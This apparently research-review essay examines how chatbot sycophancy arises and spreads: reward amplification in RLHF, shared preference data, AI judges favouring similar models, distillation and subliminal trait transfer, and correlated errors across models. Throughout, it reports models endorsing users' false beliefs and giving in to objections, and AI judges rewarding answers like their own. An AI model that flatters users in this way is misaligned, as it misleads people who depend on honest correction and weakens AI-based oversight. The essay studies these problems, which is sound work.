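Suppose the accountant believes, wrongly, that a bakery needs no licence. The base model agrees with her half the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting her. At β = 1, Z is the average of e^1 and e^0.5, or 2.18, and the covariance is 0.27. Agreement rises by 0.27/2.18, or 12 percentage points, to 62 per cent. At β = 4, when training optimises the same reward more strongly, agreement rises to 88 per cent.

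When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the theorem reduces to a comparison of average rewards. If the base model agrees with probability p, then

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting)

When optimisation is weak, agreement rises if agreeing answers get higher rewards on average. In the example, the formula predicts a rise of 12.5 points when the optimisation strength β is 1, which is close to the true figure. At β = 4, it predicts a rise of 50 points, but the true rise is 38.

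Under strong optimisation, the average reward can even predict the wrong direction of change, because the exponential gives great weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose agreeing always earns 1, while nine corrections in ten earn nothing and the tenth, exceptionally clear, earns 2. Corrections earn only 0.2 on average, and at β = 1 agreement again rises to 62 per cent. But at β = 4 it falls to 15 per cent, because training strongly favours the clear corrections. A few pieces of flattery with very high rewards could have the opposite effect.

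### How raters' bias becomes a reward

Companies commonly turn ratings into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Solving for the difference in rewards gives the log-odds of the preference, log(P/(1 − P)). The reward model would learn the gap of 0.5 in the licence example if raters chose the agreeing answer 62 per cent of the time. At β = 1, a base model that agreed half the time ends up agreeing 62 per cent of the time, matching the raters' preference. At β = 4, it agrees much more often.

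The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for real preference data. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 per cent of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. If raters favoured agreement with false beliefs at the same rates, training at β = 4 would raise that agreement from 50 per cent to about 81 per cent with either of the first two datasets and 60 per cent with the third. Nobody outside the companies knows what value of β describes their training, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

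Shapira and colleagues measure rater bias as the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and there is unlimited data, this bias equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers. If the model is only approximately right, the bias must exceed a margin that depends on the size of the error to guarantee that agreeing answers have a higher mean reward.

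Raters can prefer agreement most of the time even when its average reward is lower than the correction's. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat the correction 60 per cent of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Raters then choose agreement 54 per cent of the time overall, but the average reward for agreement is slightly lower than the reward for the correction, because the absurd answer's reward must be very low to match how rarely it wins.

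Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. Evidence from two datasets is mixed. Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions, while HH-RLHF's paid workers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. The Arena has by far the larger gap on invalid moral claims, as the conjecture predicts, but the smaller one overall. Its voters also usually compare answers from two different models, which could affect the result.

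### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using questions from the tests by Sharma and colleagues in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions, the supportive answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had over ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

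The next test was whether these gaps predict behaviour. Best-of-N selection, a simple way to optimise against a reward model, draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. In the licence example, this gives a correction only if all N answers are corrections, so agreement rises to 75 per cent with two draws and 94 per cent with four. The size of the gap makes no difference, because selection depends only on the ranking. In the experiment, agreement rose with N on questions where the rewards favoured it and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

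The direction of the drift is better established than the figure of 30 to 40 per cent. The instructions to support the user may also have made answers warmer or more assertive, and the experiment did not control for length or sentiment. The reward models had at most 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger private ones. On most questions, the correction received the higher reward. This may help explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues got with Claude 2's reward model. Best-of-N selection reduced two kinds of sycophancy, including the repetition of users' mistakes, while reinforcement learning increased both that repetition and the bias in feedback.

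### Two companies with different data

The theorem does not depend on where the ratings came from. If two companies collect their own data and both reward gaps favour agreement, both models will agree more often. Suppose the second company's raters like agreement less, so that its reward gap on the licence question is 0.2 instead of 0.5. At β = 4, its model still goes from agreeing 50 per cent of the time to 69 per cent.

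Training on approval lowers the accountant's chance of being corrected by at least one of the two chatbots from 75 per cent to 39 per cent, even if their answers are independent of each other once she has asked the question. The chatbots are like the deputies who approve most of their chief's bad plans without conferring.

How often two companies' models both drift towards flattery depends on whether their rewards favour agreement on the same questions. Suppose each company's rewards favour agreement on 35 per cent of questions. Both models would then drift on 35 per cent of questions if the two sets are identical, but on only about 12 per cent if they are unrelated. The three public reward models favour agreement on similar shares of questions, but these could be different questions. Shared datasets, AI judges and distillation could all increase the overlap, though a common human preference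 could produce it without them.

### What weakens the drift

The term p(1 − p) in the formula for weak optimisation is largest when the base model is undecided. If the base model already corrects the accountant 99 per cent of the time, the same rewards at β = 4 raise agreement from 1 per cent to only 7 per cent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident base model effectively eliminates the effect, but at β = 10 the same model would agree 60 per cent of the time. Confidence also offers little protection on questions such as whether to leave a job, where a well-informed model has reason to be undecided.

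Companies can also reward accuracy directly when a task can be checked. A program passes or fails its tests regardless of what the user believes, so a sound test gives no reward for agreeing with a mistake. Companies can't use this method for advice on a plan to open a bakery, because no such test exists for it.

Companies now train against flattery too, as Anthropic did with its artificial conversations about relationships. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 current models on messages designed to draw out undeserved agreement, and the rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. They did not examine why the rates differed, so their results do not show that training against flattery accounts for the low ones. Every model agreed more when a short profile of the user came before the question, by between 0.3 and 21.4 percentage points.

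Flattery also has sources other than ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that the text it learned from and the example answers it imitated contributed. People agree with one another in ordinary writing, so learning from that writing could make models alike even without shared ratings.

### A penalty for agreement

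Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA

They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = max(0, log(m₁/m₀)/β)

Here m₁ is the base model's average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among correcting ones. In the licence example λ is 0.5, which makes both answers worth 0.5 and keeps agreement at 50 per cent. The penalty does not remove flattery already present in the base model. Among policies no more sycophantic than the base model, the penalised policy is the closest to the result of ordinary training in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

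A separate penalty for every message would be impractical, so they also describe a single λ that holds agreement steady on average. They tested neither version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

The penalty needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief only through what it leaves out. Training could also teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by making endorsements so subtle that the detector misses them. Someone also has to know which beliefs are false. That is easy for a belief about a bakery licence, but nobody can label the accountant's whole plan as false in advance. Penalising all agreement would discourage the model from supporting good plans as well.

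### A rival account

According to Shapira and colleagues, weak training reduces flattery whenever honest answers receive more reward on average. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that flattery can persist even then. They use the Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept from economics for a learner who chooses the action that seems best under a mistaken picture of the world.

In their model, the assistant can either flatter or be honest, and each answer receives approval or disapproval. The learner's mistake is to treat honesty and agreement as opposites. If it estimates that flattery wins approval with probability θ, it assumes that honesty wins approval with probability 1 − θ. When a share q of its answers are flattering, the estimate that best fits its experience is

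θ = q × p_S + (1 − q) × (1 − p_H)

where p_S and p_H are the true approval rates for flattery and honesty. The learner flatters if θ is above one half.

Suppose users approve of honest answers 80 per cent of the time and flattering ones 60 per cent. A learner that always flatters gets 60 per cent approval and estimates that honesty would get only 40, so it continues to flatter. One that is always honest gets 80 per cent approval, estimates that flattery would get 20, and stays honest. A learner that mixes the two shifts towards flattery if more than three-quarters of its answers are flattering. Honesty is the only stable outcome when users approve of it more than half the time and of flattery less than half the time. If both rates are below half, the learner switches back and forth, because whatever it is doing looks worse than the alternative.

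The two accounts have different implications for rival companies. If Xu and colleagues are right, two companies with identical ratings could end up with different models, one flattering and one honest, depending on how each model started out. To prevent flattery, a company would also have to make it unpopular in absolute terms, not just less popular than honesty.

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They tried 100 combinations of the two approval rates in runs of 50 rounds, showing the model its ten most recent results. Flattery almost disappeared where, in theory, honesty is the only stable outcome. Results varied widely when both approval rates were high, and the models switched most often when both were low.

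This is weak evidence about how companies' training works, because the experiment never adjusted the models' weights, the numbers that training changes. The models only responded to a record of recent results. A simpler rule, repeating whatever was just approved and switching after disapproval, would also produce the most switching when both rates are low, without any mistaken belief about honesty. In ordinary training, a reward model can also score honest and flattering answers to the same question separately. As long as the assistant still gives some honest answers, their higher scores can influence training.

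## Shared preference data, AI judges and distillation

Companies can develop flattering chatbots separately, but some train on the same public ratings, have another company's model do the rating, or train on answers that another company's model wrote. Any of these practices could lead the accountant's two chatbots to flatter her on the same questions. The second would then correct the first less often than if the two had become flattering independently.

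### Preference data that several developers use

If two companies train reward models on one public dataset, both learn from the same comparisons, including those where a rater preferred a wrong answer because it sounded confident. Their assistants are therefore more likely to both tell the accountant she needs no licence than if each company had recruited its own raters.

Reuse is easiest to document for open models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the preference data behind OLMo 3, an assistant whose developers publish its training data. The data contains about 260,000 pairs of answers. In 125,000 of them, an answer from Qwen3-32B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, is always preferred to one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In another 125,000, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the preferred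 and rejected answers, which came from a pool of 23 open models. OLMo 3 therefore learned most of its preferences from other developers' products.

Blank and colleagues tested how this dataset affects two models. After a model answers a factual question correctly, the user objects in one of eleven ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The researchers count how often the model switches to a wrong answer. Preference training raised this rate in OLMo 3 from 12 to 32 per cent. Training Tülu 3, which is built on Meta's Llama 3.1, on the same dataset also more than doubled its rate, whereas Tülu 3's own preference data had lowered it slightly.

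One dataset can therefore push models of different origin in the same direction. But the experiment did not measure whether the two models gave in on the same questions. Because the preferences came mostly from models, the experiment also did not test the effect of shared human ratings.

It is plausible but unconfirmed that the most popular chatbots were trained on some of the same human ratings. Any company could train on HH-RLHF or on the published votes from Chatbot Arena, but most developers do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether ChatGPT and Gemini learned from either source. Outsiders also cannot tell whether companies use the same contractors to recruit raters. If two companies did, the same people might rate both chatbots' answers, and their tastes would influence both even if the companies shared no data. The overlap would be smaller if each company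 gave the raters different instructions.

Public leaderboards could have a similar effect. A high place on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is good advertising, so a company has a reason to train its model to please the voters there, who strongly favoured agreement even with invalid moral claims. It could try to do so without the votes themselves by tuning the model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions graded by an AI judge. Arena-Hard ranks models in nearly the same order as LMArena's voters do on hard questions, with a rank correlation of 96.7 per cent, so a developer could expect a model tuned on it to rise on LMArena. This argument rests on incentives, though, and the similar rankings do not show that the AI judge also favours agreement.

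### Judges that favour answers like their own

Many companies now use AI judges for some of the rating. If a judge gives higher scores to answers that resemble its own, training makes such answers more probable, and by the amplification theorem a small difference in scores can become a large difference in behaviour. Models trained with the same judge would then become more like it, and so more like each other. A company that uses its own model as the judge, as Anthropic did when Claude graded answers against its constitution, would keep its successive models alike without making them more like a rival's.

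Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour models trained on their own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The smaller models had not been post-trained, so they could not have picked up another assistant's habits that way. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the trained models against one another on two standard sets of questions.

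The preference leakage score measures how far, in percentage terms, each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds that student's average win rate across both judges. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 60 per cent of comparisons, and Gemini picks its own student just as often. GPT-4o's student then wins 60 per cent of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40 per cent when Gemini does, an average of 50 per cent. The 60 per cent win rate is 20 per cent higher than that average, and the same is true for Gemini's student, so the score is 20 per cent.

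For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score was 23.6 per cent with Mistral students and 27.9 per cent with Qwen students. For the Llama and Gemini pair, the scores were 16.4 and 21.9 per cent respectively. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias towards their own students when compared with each other. Li and colleagues then used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini to test different relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers.

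| Who wrote the answers the student learned from | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% or 22.3% |
| A different model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from another series by the same company | 2.8% |

In the second row, the score depends on whether the intermediate model answered prompts it had trained on or new ones. In both cases, the judge's preferences passed through two rounds of training almost unchanged.

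Much of the bias seems to depend on style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9 per cent. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, yet a small program trained for the task correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4 per cent of the time. Bias was lowest on mathematics and higher on writing and other questions with no single right answer, which is discouraging because requests for advice are often questions of this kind.

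Most of these experiments concern models that imitated a judge's answers, not models trained on its ratings. In a variant closer to the second case, Li and colleagues first trained Mistral on answers written by people, then on GPT-4o's or Gemini's choice of the better of two answers to each prompt. The score was only 5.2 per cent, equivalent to each judge preferring its own student in about 53 comparisons out of 100. Training on a judge's ratings does seem to make a student more like the judge, but much less than training on its answers does.

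The score also misses any preference that both judges share. If GPT-4o and Llama preferred flattering answers equally, this would not make either favour its own student, and the score would be zero. Their near-zero score could mean that neither is biased or that both have the same bias.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favour similar models even if one did not learn from the other. They measured similarity with a statistic called CAPA:

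CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question. Chance agreement is what that probability would be if the models had the same accuracies but answered independently. Suppose two models are each right 70 per cent of the time on questions with four options. If they are independent, both are right with probability 0.49, and both choose the same wrong option with probability 0.3 × 0.3/3, or 0.03. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52. If the models actually agree 76 per cent of the time, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. Unlike the plain rate of agreement, CAPA does not rise merely because both models are accurate.

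Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key and relied on their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure their accuracy and their similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this arises because good models resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as right 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B as right 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent against 41.

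An AI judge that has learned a falsehood will give credit to answers that repeat it. This may explain much of the result, and it is a different fault from a bias toward a familiar style. Either fault could spread through training, but Goel and colleagues observed only the judges' marks, and they acknowledge that they did not establish causation.

They also compared 130 models on two public tests, grouping them by accuracy and measuring similarity only between models from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models post-trained to follow instructions. This is consistent with shared judges and data making models alike, but also with separate companies teaching the same skills with the same public exercises.

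### Whether judges reward agreement with the user

A judge could make models alike without making them flatter users, and the evidence that it also increases flattery is mixed. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, the model gave in more often than before, but the increase was less than half of what the full dataset produced. Tülu 3's preference data also came from a GPT judge, but that model gave in slightly less often after training on it. Blank and colleagues suggest that a judge tends to pick answers by larger models, which are often more sycophantic. A judge that selects for quality may therefore pass on some flattery even if it doesn't favor agreement.

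The instructions a company gives its judge could matter too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed a test of how the values in those instructions relate to sycophancy. They give a language model pairs of answers, one more sycophantic than the other, and ask which a judge that strongly prioritised a particular value would choose. For instance, a judge told to reward supportiveness above all might mark down the answer that mentions the rent. But the test records a model's prediction about a judge, so a company would still have to check what its own judge chooses.

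### Training on another company's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and some developers openly do it with other companies' models. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examines SWE-agent-LM-32B, a programming model trained on sessions by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model picked up a way of working from Claude as well as the ability to fix bugs. It used every type of action Claude used, but relied more heavily on a few of them.

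Other cases are disputed. In early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused the Chinese company of distilling its models. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote in a letter to a US House committee dated 12 February 2026 that Chinese developers had moved on to methods combining synthetic data with preference training. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

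Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek's campaign, though the smallest, included having Claude grade answers against set criteria in a form suited to training a reward model, which would mean that one company's chatbot was acting as a judge for another's.

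In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in a letter seen by Reuters. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. He attributed the charge to anxiety about losing technological dominance and said distillation is common across the industry. In September, Anthropic extended its accusations to seven Chinese developers, according to *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the news aggregator ClawBeat. Some had allegedly passed customers' requests to Claude without telling them. If so, a customer who consulted one of those services and then Claude would have received both answers from Claude. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry,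 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September.

These claims come from competitors with a commercial interest in them. Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats* reports that the three companies Anthropic named did not respond publicly when the accusations appeared in February. It also notes that American companies commonly use the same methods to build cheaper models. The alleged campaigns mostly sought skills such as coding and reasoning, not advice. Even if every accusation is true, they concern Chinese companies training on the outputs of American models, and give no reason to think that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the three most used chatbots, were trained on each other's outputs.

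Companies do have a motive to learn from models unlike their own. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the labels of weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more when the two had initially been less similar. Of the test questions that only the weaker model had been expected to get right, the stronger model answered 42.2 per cent correctly. The gain came partly from differences between the models, so repeated training of this kind would probably use those differences up.

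### Traits carried by unrelated text

A company that distils a rival's model for its coding skill may also get traits it did not seek. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this kind of transfer in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than it had before the training.

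The effect seemed to require that teacher and student start from the same base model. A simplified version of the theory shows why. Let δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J describe how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. On the number task, the two models' outputs then differ by Jδ. If training reduces the squared difference with a small step of size η, it changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and the direction of the teacher is

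δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The step moves the student closer to the teacher whenever their outputs differ, and never moves it further away. Since the same weights also produce the answer about animals, the student can acquire the preference by imitating the numbers. The argument fails for models that started from different weights, because a given weight may not have the same function in both.

Later experiments mostly support the finding that a shared base model matters a great deal for transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. A Llama student did so in only a few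 per cent, up from none before training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also detected weak transfer between models that differed in their starting weights, training text or design. They conclude that none of these has to match for transfer to occur, although it was far stronger when all three did. Their models were tiny by current standards, and most had 160 million parameters.

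The effect may also occur only under narrow conditions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on. It also weakened or disappeared when the student was tested with different instructions from those used in training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer in a small model after adjusting all its weights, so the effect does not always require LoRA. Neither result suggests that lists of numbers are spreading habits between the major chatbots.

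Ordinary text carries more of a teacher model's traits. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes earlier work in which a teacher's bias passed between the Gemma and GPT families through written answers, even after researchers had filtered out every explicit mention of it. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested a setup closer to commercial distillation. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to risk harm to people for a business goal. Both versions answered science questions unrelated to safety, and the researchers kept only the correct answers.

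Student models from other families still differed in caution depending on their teacher. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided the harmful option in 51.5 per cent of test cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28 per cent after learning from the other teacher. When the two teachers were Mistral models, however, Granite's results differed little, so the effect depends on the models used. Later training on safety preferences made the students more cautious but did not eliminate the teacher's influence.

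The method of distillation may also matter. Instead of copying the teacher's text, a student can write its own answers and learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to them. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), one version of this method prevented a student from picking up its teacher's habit of answering in Spanish. But Tang and Yen found that a similar version still passed attitudes to harm from teacher to student. *ErrOPD* (2026) warns that such training can delay the transfer of a teacher's rare errors rather than block it.

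### A direct test with sycophancy

Blank and colleagues looked for the same kind of transfer with sycophancy. They started with the part of OLMo 3's data in which Qwen3-32B's response is always preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's. In their test, the larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

Suppose the larger model gives in to users who object 45 per cent of the time, and the smaller one 2 per cent. If a company paired their replies to such users and always marked the larger model's as better, then in pairs where only one model gave in, the reply that gave in would be marked better 98 per cent of the time. Preference training would therefore reward giving in, even though the company only wanted the student to learn from the better model.

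OLMo 3's data contained almost no such exchanges. A search found only 11 conversations in which the user corrected a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gave in. When just one of two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6 per cent of the time. Anyone checking the dataset for flattery would have concluded that the data discouraged it. Yet a student model trained on the pairs from the two Qwen models gave in 35 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answer was always preferred, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

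They then trained 15 students using different pairs of teachers from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates. They used a method that had worked for another unwanted behaviour to find the 60,000 training pairs that seemed most responsible, but removing those pairs did not reduce sycophancy. The sycophancy apparently comes from many slight differences spread across the data.

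Students that only copied the winning answers showed less than half the increase. A company that only trains its model to copy a flattering rival's answers may therefore pass on less of the flattery than one that also trains it to prefer those answers to a weaker model's. A company could produce the same effect without a rival by pairing answers from its own large and small models. The students had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covered factual questions under pressure, not flattery such as praising a plan to open a bakery.

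### Ranking the channels

Distillation has the strongest evidence, if the term includes training on preference pairs written by other models. In experiments across model families, changing the teacher model changed how sycophantic the student was. Developers of open models use such data, and there are many allegations that developers of closed models do too. But there is no evidence that the three leading American chatbots learned from each other.

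AI judges come next. Their preference for answers like their own is well established, but there is only slight evidence that training on a judge's ratings makes a model more like that judge, and the evidence on whether judges reward agreement is contradictory. Shared human ratings come last. The mechanism is simple and the datasets are public, but nobody has shown that two major companies' chatbots flatter users in the same way because the same people rated them.

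Shared pretraining text or a general human liking for agreement could produce the same similarity. Developers could tell these explanations apart by publishing how often each version of a model gives in on each question after every stage of training. They would also need to disclose who wrote and who rated each answer in the preference data, and to repeat some training runs with one input changed.

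| Possible cause | What the records or repeated training should show |
|---|---|
| Common pretraining text | Models flatter on the same questions before post-training begins |
| A common human liking for agreement | Newly recruited raters, judging the company's own answers, produce the same flattery |
| Shared human ratings | Replacing those ratings with new ones makes companies' models flatter on different questions |
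| A shared AI judge | Changing the judge but not the answers has that effect |
| Distillation | Removing text by other companies' models has that effect, even if the text contains no flattery |

Several causes could operate at once, so the size of each change would matter more than whether it occurred. Companies could allow the first comparison without releasing private conversations or model weights. They could let an outside researcher put the same thousand questions to their stored versions, as Blank and colleagues did with OLMo 3.

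## How often different models make the same mistakes

Outsiders can measure how much models' errors overlap by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. This works whatever the cause of the overlap, so they can do it even though they can't see how companies train their chatbots.

### Wrong answers on public tests

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, history and computer science. Stanford's HELM covers models from the larger companies, while the Hugging Face leaderboard covers open models that anyone can download and modify. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

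Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both chose a wrong one at random would agree a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60 per cent of the time on average. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers chance agreement to 12.7 per cent, but the average was 42.3 per cent. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would by chance. Two HELM models with no publicly stated connection, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed.

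In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated a quarter of the combinations themselves and subtracted their ratings from the models' to get each model's errors. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each feature of a pair adds to its agreement when the others stay the same.

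| | HELM | Hugging Face | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 | 20 |
| Items per model | 14,042 | 12,032 | 1,800 |
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points | no clear effect |
| Same base architecture | not available | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both models more accurate than average by one standard deviation | +13.5 points | +5.0 points | +0.09 in correlation |

On HELM, accuracy matters about six times as much as a shared company for how often two models make the same mistakes. A client who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get more overlap in errors than with two mediocre models. Part of this could be a selection effect, because a weak model gets many easy questions wrong more or less at random, while a strong one fails mainly on questions where one wrong answer looks right.

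Two strong models that share most of their mistakes can be a better choice than two weak models whose mistakes are independent. Suppose the weak models are each wrong on 40 per cent of questions. The second corrects 60 per cent of the first one's mistakes, and both are wrong on 16 per cent of all questions. If the strong models are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions and both wrong on 7 per cent, the second corrects only 30 per cent of the first one's mistakes, but both are wrong less than half as often as the weak pair.

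Some shared mistakes come from errors in the test. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, the test behind the Hugging Face data. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer. For six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, and every pair of models still shared more wrong answers than chance would predict. The excess for a typical pair was about 6 percentage points, compared with 30 in Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data. Even a 6-point gap is 13 standard deviations above chance when a pair has some 4,600 shared errors. The amount of overlap evidently depends heavily on which models are compared or how the test collects their answers.

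### What shared errors do to judging and hiring

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This made the scores of weaker models too high, especially those from the same company as the grading model, because shared mistakes were marked correct. It made the scores of stronger models too low, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the grading model had made a mistake. If the accountant uses one chatbot to check another's advice, the check will likewise miss any mistake the two share.

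They then simulated firms that use models to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. But this is weak evidence of shared error, because 20 firms that all judged perfectly would interview the same quarter of applicants and reject the other 75 per cent.

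A second simulation let each firm hire one person and treated the human ratings as the truth. Among the markets that used models, the best applicants were least likely to find work when every firm used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when firms used the latest models from five companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random. Here the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. A single model also had advantages for applicants. Those who were hired got jobs they liked better, and sending 30 applications instead of one only doubled an applicant's chances of getting a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms ranked at random.

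### When hard questions explain the overlap

Nikhil Garg, who worked on this study, later co-wrote a challenge to it, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026). The paper argues that models can agree "too much" only relative to a null model, which describes how often they would agree if nothing linked them. The leaderboard comparison assumed that a model that gets a question wrong is equally likely to choose any wrong option. But suppose 75 per cent of wrong answers go to one tempting option, 15 per cent to another and 10 per cent to the third. Two unconnected models would then choose the same option on 59.5 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, almost exactly the HELM figure.

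Difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and two models answer independently within each half.

| | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model is right | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Both are wrong | 1% | 49% | 25% |
| Both would be wrong, judging only by the accuracy above | 1% | 49% | 16% |

A null model based only on each model's overall accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 16 per cent of questions. They are both wrong on 25 per cent, so their errors have a correlation of 0.375 over the whole test, although the correlation is zero within both the easy and hard halves. Accounting for difficulty can also turn a positive correlation negative. If the models were both wrong on 45 per cent of the hard questions instead of 49 per cent, the correlation would still be 0.29 over the whole test, but −0.19 among the hard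 questions.

To apply this to real data, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method that designers of school examinations use to separate the ability of pupils from the difficulty of questions:

probability that model j is right on item i = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

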